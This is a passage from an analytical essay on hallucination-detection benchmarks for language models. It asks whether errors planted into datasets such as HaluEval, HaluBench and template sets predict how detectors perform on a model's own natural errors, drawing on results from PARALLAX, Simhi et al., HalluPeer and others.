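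Traces also occur in errors that people write. TruthfulQA pairs each of its 817 questions with a true answer and a common misconception. In *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, Marín (2026) trained a classifier on sentence embeddings and reached an AUROC of 0.731 on this set. He attributes the result to style, because the true answers tend to be longer and more cautious than the short, direct false ones. Two methods that were not trained on the dataset, including one that measured each answer's similarity to the question, scored below 0.4, which means they tended to rank the misconceptions above the true answers.

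### A large test of detectors, with large problems

Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) make the broadest criticism of these benchmarks in *PARALLAX*. They tested 22 detectors on six datasets and concluded that much of the field's reported progress comes from the way the datasets were made. They studied 12 models but ran all 22 detectors on only one, Llama-3.3-70B. For the other 11, they ran a few detectors on two of the datasets.

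Hussain and Kantarcioglu use a text-similarity baseline as a control. It compares the words of the false answer with those of the correct one, giving more weight to rare words, and uses no information from inside a language model. Its AUROC on HaluEval was 0.98, so they argue that a detector with a similar score may be responding only to wording.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu also introduce a detector, DRIFT. It takes the average hidden state at four of the model's upper layers, computes the differences between layers and feeds them to a classifier trained on labelled examples. DRIFT's AUROC on HaluEval was 0.96, but it fell to 0.62 when they replaced the benchmark's answers with replies that the model generated live.

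The following table gives their results for the baseline and three of the detectors. SAPLMA is a classifier from 2023 that uses the last token's hidden state at one layer. The activation-variance detector measures how much the hidden states vary when the model answers the same question ten times.

| | HaluEval | HaluBench | TruthfulQA | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the false answers | ChatGPT | Mostly ChatGPT and GPT-4o | People | Natural errors |
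| Text-similarity baseline | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.69 | None |
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Activation variance | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.27 | 0.78 |

The general warning is sound, but the evidence has serious flaws, including one in the baseline. The baseline's printed formula compares a false answer with the correct answer to the same question, which a detector in use would not have. This comparison crudely checks whether an answer is true instead of testing for construction traces. The formula also gives no score for a correct answer. If each correct answer were compared with itself, it would get the maximum score of 1, any false answer with different words would score less, and the AUROC would be 1.00 on every dataset. The reported values range from 0.69 to 0.98, so the researchers must have calculated something else.

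Another problem is that the paper describes HaluEval as putting the correct and false answers in the same prompt. It calls this arrangement "teacher-forced", a narrower meaning than the usual one of feeding a model text it did not write. A detector could exploit such a prompt. But Li and colleagues' main test gives the model only one answer, so a score obtained with both answers in the prompt does not discredit every result on HaluEval.

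The fall from 0.96 to 0.62 is also hard to interpret. Live replies differ from ChatGPT's falsehoods in both style and the errors they contain, so the drop could mean that natural errors are harder to detect. Hussain and Kantarcioglu don't explain how they labelled the new replies. Other tables in their paper give DRIFT's score on the original HaluEval answers as 0.91 and 0.64, and 0.64 is almost as low as the score on live replies.

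The paper states that every detector scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but its table gives 0.78 for activation variance and 0.39 for a detector called PRISM. If 0.78 is correct, activation variance detected natural errors fairly well. If it is a mistake, the other figures need checking too.

The conclusions depend most on how HaluBench is treated. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe it as freely generated answers and take the scores of 0.91 for DRIFT and SAPLMA as proof that these detectors work without construction traces. But Ravi and colleagues made most of its false answers by editing correct ones or taking them from HaluEval. If half the HaluEval examples are false, a random sample of 250 false answers from HaluBench would contain about six natural errors. The baseline's score of 0.77 also suggests that wording matters on HaluBench, although a diagram in the paper puts that score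 at about 0.50.

When HaluBench is classified as a manufactured set, the results are worse for the two recommended detectors. Both do very well on HaluBench but no better than chance on RAGTruth, the only one of these four sets made of natural errors. Their scores on TruthfulQA, 0.73 and 0.75, are almost the same as the 0.731 that Marín got from sentence embeddings without any hidden states from the model under test, so the detectors may have picked up the same difference in style.

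### Is the instruction to blame?

Marín's main experiment tests whether errors written on instruction are easier to detect than other errors. He collected 212 questions in nine fields, including programming, medicine and finance, and wrote correct answers from reliable sources. Someone without expertise then answered the same questions from memory, writing down whatever seemed right. Marín calls these answers *confabulations*. He kept their lengths within 20% of those of the correct answers, and the averages were 57.3 and 55.6 words.

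He compared the confabulations with two other sets. For one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote plausible false answers to the same 212 questions. The other was a random sample of 500 pairs from HaluEval. Marín turned the questions and answers into embeddings and counted an error as detected if the question was more similar to the correct answer than to the false one. Guessing would succeed 50% of the time. He repeated the test with four programs for making embeddings:

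| Embedding program | Human confabulations | Claude's false answers | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 69.3% | 72.6% | 95.4% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 78.3% | 75.9% | 97.2% |
| bge-small-en-v1.5 | 71.7% | 73.1% | 96.6% |
| gte-small | 69.3% | 73.6% | 88.4% |

Marín concludes that a method with a score of 95% on HaluEval is probably detecting traces of prompted fabrication. The middle column counts against this explanation, because Claude also wrote its answers on instruction, yet they were about as hard to detect as the human ones. The small differences go in both directions, and with only 212 questions, each percentage is uncertain by about six points either way. Something else must therefore make HaluEval easy, such as its questions, its very short correct answers or the way ChatGPT wrote in 2023.

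Claude's answers may still carry traces. The test measures only similarity to the question, so a classifier trained on Claude's phrasing might recognize them. The human comparison also does not establish how detectable natural errors are, because all the confabulations came from one person, and people may make different errors from language models.

The HaluEval figures also look odd. With two of the embedding programs, the average similarity between a correct answer and its false counterpart was only 0.10 to 0.11, a level more typical of unrelated texts. Yet the examples Li and colleagues print are closely related, such as Highway 60 and Highway 70, or the Conservative and Labour parties. A long false answer that repeats the question, like the one about Albany, should also be more similar to the question than a three-word correct answer, which would lower the detection rate. And ChatGPT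 did no better than chance when given both answers. A possible explanation is that Marín's test matched some answers with the wrong questions, so its HaluEval result needs an independent check. The comparison between human and Claude answers doesn't depend on that result.

Detection of the human confabulations varied widely by subject. Marín's test detected 56.9% of the errors in subjects where answers follow a fixed pattern, such as technical specifications. For example, the person described GROUP BY, a database command that combines rows, as a way of dividing a query among several computers, but used the usual database vocabulary. The test detected 87.8% of the errors in general knowledge about how things work. Asked how the CRISPR tool edits genes, the person described correcting misfolded proteins, which brought in words from another part of biology.

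Embeddings therefore seem to reflect changes in vocabulary more than changes in truth. Marín predicts that they cannot separate answers that differ only in a fact, such as "Sydney" and "Canberra" for the capital of Australia. The template's wrong numbers are an extreme case, since the sentences containing 2441 and 2438 are otherwise identical.

### Defences, and how the template set does on them

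Builders can reduce traces while they write the examples or measure them afterwards. Matching length and style, as Marín and Xie and colleagues did, removes the most obvious clues. Builders can also have the same model write both the correct and the false answers, as Padhi and colleagues did for Granite Guardian, so that its writing patterns appear in both. The model might still write differently when asked for false answers, so the builder still needs a text-only baseline.

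The other important check is a *held-out generator*. The detector trains on errors from some models and is tested on errors from a model left out of the training data. If its score falls sharply, it had probably learned how particular models write. Xie and colleagues ran this test and report that their detectors transferred well between generators. Mixing training data from several models also made the detectors more robust. But mixing isn't always enough. In the training results of Qiu and colleagues, using three generators did not prevent the drop on outside English text and agent records.

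The template set of Yeats and colleagues satisfies some of these requirements by design. A person wrote the sentence pattern once, and correct and corrupted replies share it, so no generator's habits distinguish them. A wrong number also leaves the length and wording almost unchanged. The other corruptions are less well matched. The table gives the AUROC on multiplication questions of the simplest useful rule that reads only the reply:

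| Corruption | Rule | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number (level 1) | Rank the last digits by how suspect they are | 0.68 |
| Hedge or "not" | Look for a word between "is" and the number | 1.00 |
| Swapped question | None, because the replies are identical | 0.50 |
| Repetition | Count the sentences | 1.00 |
| Truncation | Look for the final full stop | 1.00 |

Swapping the question is the only corruption that a program can't detect at all from the answer alone. A program that also reads the question can detect the swap because the answer doesn't repeat the question's wording. Wrong numbers are the next hardest to detect.

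In a sense, the three perfect scores are legitimate. Truncation is meant to create unfinished sentences, so a rule that finds one has found a real fault. But no detector can beat a baseline of 1.00, so a high score on these corruptions cannot show that the detector understands hedging, contradiction or completeness.

Template sets can't be tested on a held-out generator, because a single pattern produces every example. The statistics in the Yeats study were not trained on that pattern, so this is less of a problem there, but the researchers chose the best layer for each statistic on the same sentences they used to measure AUROC. With a second pattern, such as "Multiplying 46 by 53 gives 2441", they could choose the layer on one pattern and measure AUROC on the other.

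## Whether corrupted answers can stand in for a model's own errors

Someone who runs a chatbot wants to know how well a detector will catch the chatbot's own mistakes. A score on corrupted answers helps only if those answers are a good surrogate for natural errors. The argument that they are has three premises:

1. A model's internal states when it reads a planted error resemble its states when it makes an error itself.
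2. The benchmark contains the kinds of error that occur in use, in similar proportions.
3. Detectors that do well on planted errors also do well on natural ones.

Yeats and colleagues assert the premise about internal states, but their experiment tests none of the three premises. The premise about scores matters most in practice, and researchers can check it by running the same detector on corrupted answers and on a model's own errors. It could hold even if the others failed. For example, a detector that looks up each claim in an encyclopedia does not use hidden states, so its scores do not depend on the premise about internal states.

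### Reading an error and making one

In one respect, Yeats and colleagues are right that the model has no "awareness" of who wrote a reply, because a language model computes its hidden states from the tokens alone. If Llama wrote "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2441" and later read the same sentence under teacher forcing, its hidden states would be identical both times, apart from rounding.

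But a model can still tell from the wording that someone else wrote a text. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of inserted passages that went against its usual preferences, with no false alarms, although the study tested preferences rather than facts. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) argues that models trained further after the initial stage recognize and react to their own output. Its experiments include Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a larger relative of the model in the Yeats study.

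For hallucination detection, a bigger problem is which errors the model reads. A builder who adds three to 2438 ignores what Llama would have answered, whereas a model's own errors are usually answers to which it gave a high probability. Suppose a detector uses *surprise*, the negative logarithm of the probability *p* that the model assigns to an answer:

surprise = −log *p*

The following probabilities are made up:

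| Source of the error | Probability of the right answer | Probability of the wrong answer | Surprise of the right answer | Surprise of the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted by the builder | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 6.9 |
| Made by the model | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.7 |

The model gives the planted error a much lower probability than the right answer, so the detector catches it easily. On the question that the model gets wrong, the model gives the error a higher probability than the right answer, so the detector ranks the two in the wrong order. The three statistics in the Yeats study do not use these probabilities, but the model computes the probabilities from its hidden states, so the statistics might have the same weakness.

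### Errors from ignorance and errors despite knowledge

A model can also get a question wrong when it is able to answer it correctly. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) separated these errors from those caused by ignorance. They asked a model each trivia question six times, once taking the most probable words and five times with some randomness. They counted the model as knowing the answer if all six replies contained it and as ignorant if none did, and they left out the remaining questions.

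They then changed the prompt to see whether a model would get a question wrong that it had just answered correctly six times. They used four kinds of prompt:

- an instruction to be entirely factual and precise
- a request in the voice of an invented person
- a story, with typing errors, about two students who only need to pass a test
- three examples of questions with false answers

Across two sets of questions, three models wrongly answered 4% to 24% of the questions they knew the answers to. The false examples generally caused the most errors, but even the instruction to be factual caused some. With that instruction, Llama-3.1-8B named the Arctic fox as Greenland's national animal, although it normally named the polar bear.

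Simhi and colleagues added a line to the prompt telling the model to answer factually regardless of any problems in the text. This corrected 9% to 51% of the errors the model made despite knowing the answer, but only about 1% to 3% of the errors it made because it didn't know.

This distinction explains how a model can reject a planted error but accept its own, a gap like the one Wu and colleagues found in multiplication. If Llama can work out 46 × 53, the planted answer 2441 conflicts with the product it computes, and its hidden states may reflect the conflict. If it can't work out the product and writes 2458, it may have no better answer that conflicts with 2458. Errors despite knowledge fall between these cases, because the model can produce the right answer but the prompt has led it to a wrong one. Sun and colleagues trained probes on addition that recovered the right digit even when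 the model wrote a wrong one, which suggests that a detector could catch some errors of this kind.

### Training on somebody else's errors

Simhi and colleagues also tested whether false answers from another source can train a detector for a model's own errors. Their *generic* training set paired each question with its correct answer and a plausible false one that they prompted Mistral to write. Their *model-specific* set used the target model's own answers, both correct ones and errors it made despite knowing the correct answer. For each set, they trained a simple classifier on the target model's hidden states at the last token of the answer.

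They tested both classifiers on the target model's own answers. The classifier trained on generic examples was always less accurate, for all three models.

This is evidence against the premise about internal states, but the comparison favors the model-specific classifier because it was trained on the same kind of example as the test, while the generic one was not. The generic set also has a different author and doesn't account for whether the target model has learned the answer. Training each model's classifier on another model's unprompted errors would help separate these effects.

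Researchers can also use a model-specific set to train a detector that predicts an error before the model answers. Simhi and colleagues trained a classifier on the hidden state at the last token of the question, and it performed well above chance. A generic set cannot be used this way because it pairs the same question with both a right and a false answer, so the hidden state at that token is identical for both.

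Even natural errors collected from one model may not represent the errors of another. For each pair of models, Simhi and colleagues took the questions whose answers both models knew, then divided the number both got wrong by the number at least one got wrong. The results ranged from 0.1 to 0.36, where 1 would mean that the two models failed on exactly the same questions. A fixed list of errors therefore cannot match what several models get wrong, whether the benchmark's builder planted the errors or collected them from a model.

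Simhi and colleagues used prompts designed to cause mistakes, so the resulting errors are not fully natural either. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a comparison of detection benchmarks, has a middle category for errors that researchers elicit under deliberately arranged conditions. Simhi and colleagues' findings do seem to extend beyond a single prompt, since a classifier trained on errors from one kind of prompt lost only about five points of accuracy on errors from another.

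### A test the template would allow

Yeats and colleagues could test their premise with little extra work. They could give Llama the question and the beginning of the reply, "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is", and let it supply the number. Any wrong number would be Llama's own error in the benchmark's exact wording. They could then put a different wrong number of similar size in the same sentence and compare the scores.

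| | Questions Llama gets right | Questions Llama gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | In the benchmark | In the benchmark, but not marked |
| Llama's own errors | None | Missing from the benchmark |

If planted errors were easy to detect on questions Llama gets right and hard to detect on questions it gets wrong, the model's knowledge would explain the difference. If Llama's own errors were harder to detect than planted ones on the same questions, planted errors would be a poor substitute even with knowledge held fixed.

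### What goes wrong in real conversations

Checking the premise about the mix of errors requires a count of the errors models make in use. Ren and colleagues counted them in 800 exchanges from recorded chats. Of the 251 responses with hallucinations, 157 (62.5%) conflicted with facts, 85 (33.9%) with the user's request, and 9 (3.6%) with the response itself or the earlier conversation.

These categories roughly match three of the template's corruptions: wrong numbers, irrelevant replies and repeated statements that contradict each other. The count does not include correct answers with a hedge. An unfinished reply might count as a conflict with the request.

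The mix affects how detectors compare. For a mixture, the AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for each type, weighted by how common the type is:

AUROC = *w*₁*A*₁ + *w*₂*A*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*A*ₖ

*A*ᵢ is the AUROC for one type and *w*ᵢ is its share of the hallucinations. With the level 3 figures for the combined set and the proportions from real chats, the attention score would have an AUROC of

(0.625 × 0.60) + (0.339 × 0.96) + (0.036 × 0.08) = 0.70

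The same calculation for all three statistics gives the following:

| Mix of errors | Hidden score | Matrix entropy | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five corruptions, equally common | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Three corruptions, in the proportions of real chats | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

Matrix entropy is the best of the three in the first row and the worst in the second. It does well on contradictory repetition, which makes up a fifth of the equal mix but has hardly any counterpart in the chats. The figures are rough because they use the best layer for each type of error. Real replies that conflict with a request are also probably subtler than the synthetic ones, such as an answer about multiplication to a question about a battle.

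The template's subjects are more realistic. Its questions about products, years and counts all involve numbers or dates, and the chat topics with the highest hallucination rates were "Math & Number Problems" and "Dates, Time & Calendar Information", at 60% each.

The count comes from chats with 25 models between April and August 2023, so a current chatbot may produce a different mix. Ren and colleagues kept only English conversations with exactly two exchanges and left out groups of conversations that mainly involved stories or code. Agreement between the annotators was only moderate, and a single person annotated half of the conversations. The rarest kind of conflict appeared only nine times, so a few different judgments would change its share considerably.

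### Proportions of right and wrong answers

The proportion of false answers in a test set also affects at least some measures, such as F1 and *precision*, the share of flagged answers that are actually false. Ren and colleagues tested six language models as detectors on the chats, and the best, Qwen-3-32B, reached an F1 of 0.64. It caught 64.5% of the hallucinations, and 63.3% of the responses it flagged contained one. That means it raised about 94 false alarms among the 549 responses without hallucinations, or 17%.

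If half the responses had contained hallucinations, the same rates would have given an F1 of 0.71. A program that flagged everything would score 0.48 on the chats and 0.67 on a balanced benchmark. A drop in F1 from a balanced set of planted errors to a sample of real conversations can therefore come partly from the lower proportion of false answers, even if the detector handles true and false answers equally well in both. AUROC does not depend on that proportion, so it is better for this comparison.

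### Errors that builders leave out

Natural errors sometimes occur together. *OptArgus* (2026) tests detectors on mathematical models that language models write from descriptions of planning problems. One part of its benchmark contains single planted errors, and another contains natural output. A natural example may have several errors that interact, and similar types of error become hard to tell apart, so the expert annotators used coarser labels for this part. A detector that can precisely identify a single planted error may therefore face a different task when one error has led to others.

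Builders can also plant only the errors they think of. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) had models write false completions of computer code in four categories, then used them to train another model to complete code without inventing things. The paper acknowledges that the categories miss some common programming mistakes, such as counting one step too many or too few. The trained model supplied the exact missing code in more than 60% of cases on a benchmark with the same four categories, but in only about 4% on edits by real developers. The second task is harder in other ways, since developers often add several words at once and the score requires an exact match. The model scored only 0.2% on the developers' edits before training, so the training still helped.

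*Fact over Fiction* (2026), a study of Sinhala-to-English translation, describes a 2021 method in which a program damaged good sentences and a language model rebuilt them into fluent sentences with the wrong meaning. It also reports a 2023 objection that such errors differ fundamentally from those translation systems really make. Real errors include repeated text and output that is largely or completely unrelated to the source sentence. Changing one detail in an otherwise correct translation would not imitate either.

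### From planted errors to real peer reviews

In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained detectors only on planted errors in peer reviews, then tested them on genuine ones. To plant the errors, they had a language model change individual sentences in human-written reviews of conference papers, for example by misreporting a number from the paper. They then removed changes that left the meaning the same. Their largest detector, a fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, reached an F1 of 0.90 at identifying which reviews contained planted errors.

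When two models that had not produced any training data planted the errors, the detectors' F1 changed by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average. The detectors had probably not just learned how one model writes.

For the test on genuine errors, people examined 1,161 reviews from another conference and found 20 hallucinations. The detector caught all 20, but it also flagged 22.1% of the reviews without one. If each error was in a different review, the number of false alarms was

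0.221 × (1,161 − 20) ≈ 252

so only about 7% of the flagged reviews contained a genuine error. An editor who relied on the detector would have had to check 272 reviews instead of 1,161, which saves a lot of work. As an automatic judge of reviewers, it would be wrong far too often.

The perfect detection rate is also uncertain because it comes from only 20 errors. A detector that catches 86% of such errors would still catch all 20 about one time in twenty.

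False alarms were probably rarer on the benchmark itself. The version of the detector trained and tested on the second conference had a precision of 0.96 and caught 85% of the reviews with planted errors. If half the reviews in that test were clean, it wrongly flagged about 4% of the clean ones. This figure is only loosely comparable with the 22.1%, because the two versions were trained on different data.

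One reason for a difference could be that the benchmark's clean reviews were unusually clean. To avoid starting from unreliable reviews, Lin and colleagues used only those whose main points agreed with the conference's summary of all the reviews. Ordinary reviews are messier, and in a separate sample of flagged reviews the researchers found false alarms where a reviewer had merely quoted an exaggerated claim from the paper. Unrealistic correct answers can distort a benchmark's score even when its errors are made with great care.

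The result gives some support to the premise about scores. It shows that a detector trained on errors planted by a language model can catch mistakes in reviews written by people, but it does not test whether the detector would catch the mistakes a language model makes when it writes a whole review.

### How far scores fall

Other comparisons of planted and natural errors use material quite unlike a one-line answer. *DetailVerifyBench* (2026) asks models to mark the false words in long descriptions of images. Gemini-3-Pro-Preview had an F1 of 0.64 on planted errors and 0.10 on real ones, while GPT-5.4 had 0.45 and 0.07. The paper suggests this is because a planted error is a local change to clean text, whereas a real one is tied to how the model produced the description.

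*HalluGen* (2025) found a smaller drop. It studies programs that restore damaged images and sometimes invent details. A detector trained on artificial errors had an AUROC of 0.91 on new artificial errors that contradicted the recorded data and 0.77 on those compatible with it. On real restorations, its AUROC was 0.73, so testing only on errors that contradicted the data would have greatly overstated its performance.

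A comparison of synthetic and real errors can also go wrong if the "real" errors are not natural. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) tested detectors that measure how similar an answer is to a supplied document. When the false answers came from other questions, the detector flagged none of the faithful answers. On HaluEval, it flagged every one. The paper presents this as a contrast between synthetic and real hallucinations, but ChatGPT wrote HaluEval's false answers on instruction, so the result shows how much two kinds of manufactured error can differ. On a third set, with errors from an early GPT-3 model, the score ran in the opposite direction.

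Earlier studies of text also found that performance dropped for the dialogue detectors trained on swapped names and for Lynx. The *PARALLAX* study and Marín's experiment suggest the same, although both have problems with their HaluEval results.

### Why a good synthetic score guarantees nothing

Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) study the general problem mathematically in *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?* They consider a classifier trained on artificial examples and used on real ones, where the same rule determines the correct label in both.

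A simplified version of their reasoning starts with the favorable case. Let *Q* be the distribution of artificial examples and *P* the distribution of real ones, and suppose that no example is more than *C* times as common in *P* as in *Q*. Any set of examples then has at most *C* times as much probability in real use as in the benchmark. This includes the set that the classifier gets wrong, so

error on *P* ≤ *C* × error on *Q*

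With *C* = 5 and an error rate of 2% on the artificial examples, the error rate on real ones cannot exceed 10%.

The guarantee fails if some real examples never occur in the artificial set, because no finite *C* is then large enough. Templates normally have this problem. A chatbot might answer the question about 46 × 53 with four lines of working and a mistake in the third, but the template cannot produce such a reply. Odunlami and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible classifier can be nearly perfect on the artificial examples and as bad as possible on the real ones missing from the artificial set. More artificial data does not help, because it never includes the missing examples.

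Making the artificial examples look realistic is not enough either. The proof holds even when every real example is very close to an artificial one, as long as the classifier's output can change abruptly between them. Ruling out such abrupt changes restores a guarantee, but the guarantee weakens as more real examples fall far from the artificial ones.

As an extreme case, they used 32,200 artificial counterparts to real photographs to construct a classifier with an error rate of at most 0.5% on the artificial images and 99.25% on the real ones. Classifiers they trained in the ordinary way did much better, and those that made fewer errors on artificial images also tended to make fewer on real ones. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that good performance on planted errors will carry over to a model's own errors, but it doesn't show that such performance usually fails to carry over.

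### When natural errors are too scarce

Benchmark builders often plant errors because they have no real ones to use. Jing and colleagues wanted to test methods for checking text produced at a travel company. Their four datasets came from systems already in use, but all 468 examples were correct. They had GPT-4o write false examples so they could measure whether a detector caught errors.

They tried to base the changes on mistakes a model might plausibly make. For instance, if a listing mentioned three bedrooms and two bathrooms, a model could mix up the two numbers. They wrote detailed instructions to produce such errors, and noted that a general instruction might not produce subtle enough changes.

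Natural errors take more work to collect when they are rare. At the rate in the chats from 2023, someone who wanted 100 false responses would have to examine about 320. At the rate in the peer reviews, they would have to examine about 5,800, and an expert would have to read a technical paper for each one. Lin and colleagues give this difficulty as their reason for planting errors. Collecting natural errors also gets harder as models become more accurate.

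The scarcity of natural errors is a good reason to use planted ones while developing a detector, but it doesn't make planted errors more like natural ones. Scarcity is also less of a problem in some subjects than in others. Anyone can ask a model thousands of multiplication questions and check the answers with a calculator. Bolton and colleagues did this with small models and collected thousands of wrong answers. For the questions in the Yeats dataset, natural errors are scarce only if the model seldom makes them.

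A small natural sample is still useful when a large one isn't available. The 20 genuine errors in the peer reviews were too few to measure the detection rate precisely, but the 1,141 reviews without errors gave a good estimate of the false alarm rate. False alarms were the detector's main weakness. Correct answers from real use are plentiful even where errors are rare, so a builder can test a detector for false alarms on them.

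### Diagnosing, predicting and ranking

How much the difference between planted and natural errors matters depends on what a researcher uses the benchmark for. One use is to diagnose a detector, which means finding out what changes its score. If the attention score falls when a reply repeats itself with different numbers, that finding holds even if chatbots never write such replies. Yeats and colleagues ask this kind of question in their title, and a template suits it well because the builder controls every difference between two replies.

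Corrupted answers are also of limited use for diagnosis, because a detector that relies on signs of a failed calculation, like the probes of Sun and colleagues, may miss planted errors but still catch natural ones.

*Predicting* how often a detector will succeed in use is much harder, because it requires realistic errors, realistic correct answers and, for measures such as precision, realistic proportions of the two. The fall from 0.64 to 0.10 on image descriptions shows how badly a prediction can fail. Belikova and Rykov treat every score as a property of a detector and a benchmark together. On this view, an AUROC of 0.92 on badly wrong products describes how well the hidden score works on that set of sentences, and claims about its performance elsewhere need separate evidence.

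Planted errors can still rank detectors correctly if they make all the scores too high, as long as the order stays the same. *DetailVerifyBench* found that its models ranked in much the same order on planted and real errors, and it recommends planted errors for comparing models on a large scale. This result and the correlation that Odunlami and colleagues found among ordinary image classifiers are the best evidence for the surrogate argument.

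Both results compare systems that work in broadly similar ways. A model that is better at matching a description to an image will probably find more errors of either kind. Detectors based on hidden states differ more from one another. Matrix entropy and the hidden score respond to repetition in opposite directions, so the ranking of the three statistics changed when the proportions from real chats replaced equal ones.

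A ranking can also reflect how well each detector has been tuned to one dataset. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) recommends tuning a detector on one dataset and testing it on another, even if the detector needs no training, because its settings may still suit only the data used to choose them. According to the paper, no known detector based purely on internal states had been tested this way. For the statistics in the Yeats study, this would mean choosing a layer using the template's replies, then measuring the AUROC at that same layer on natural errors such as those in RAGTruth.
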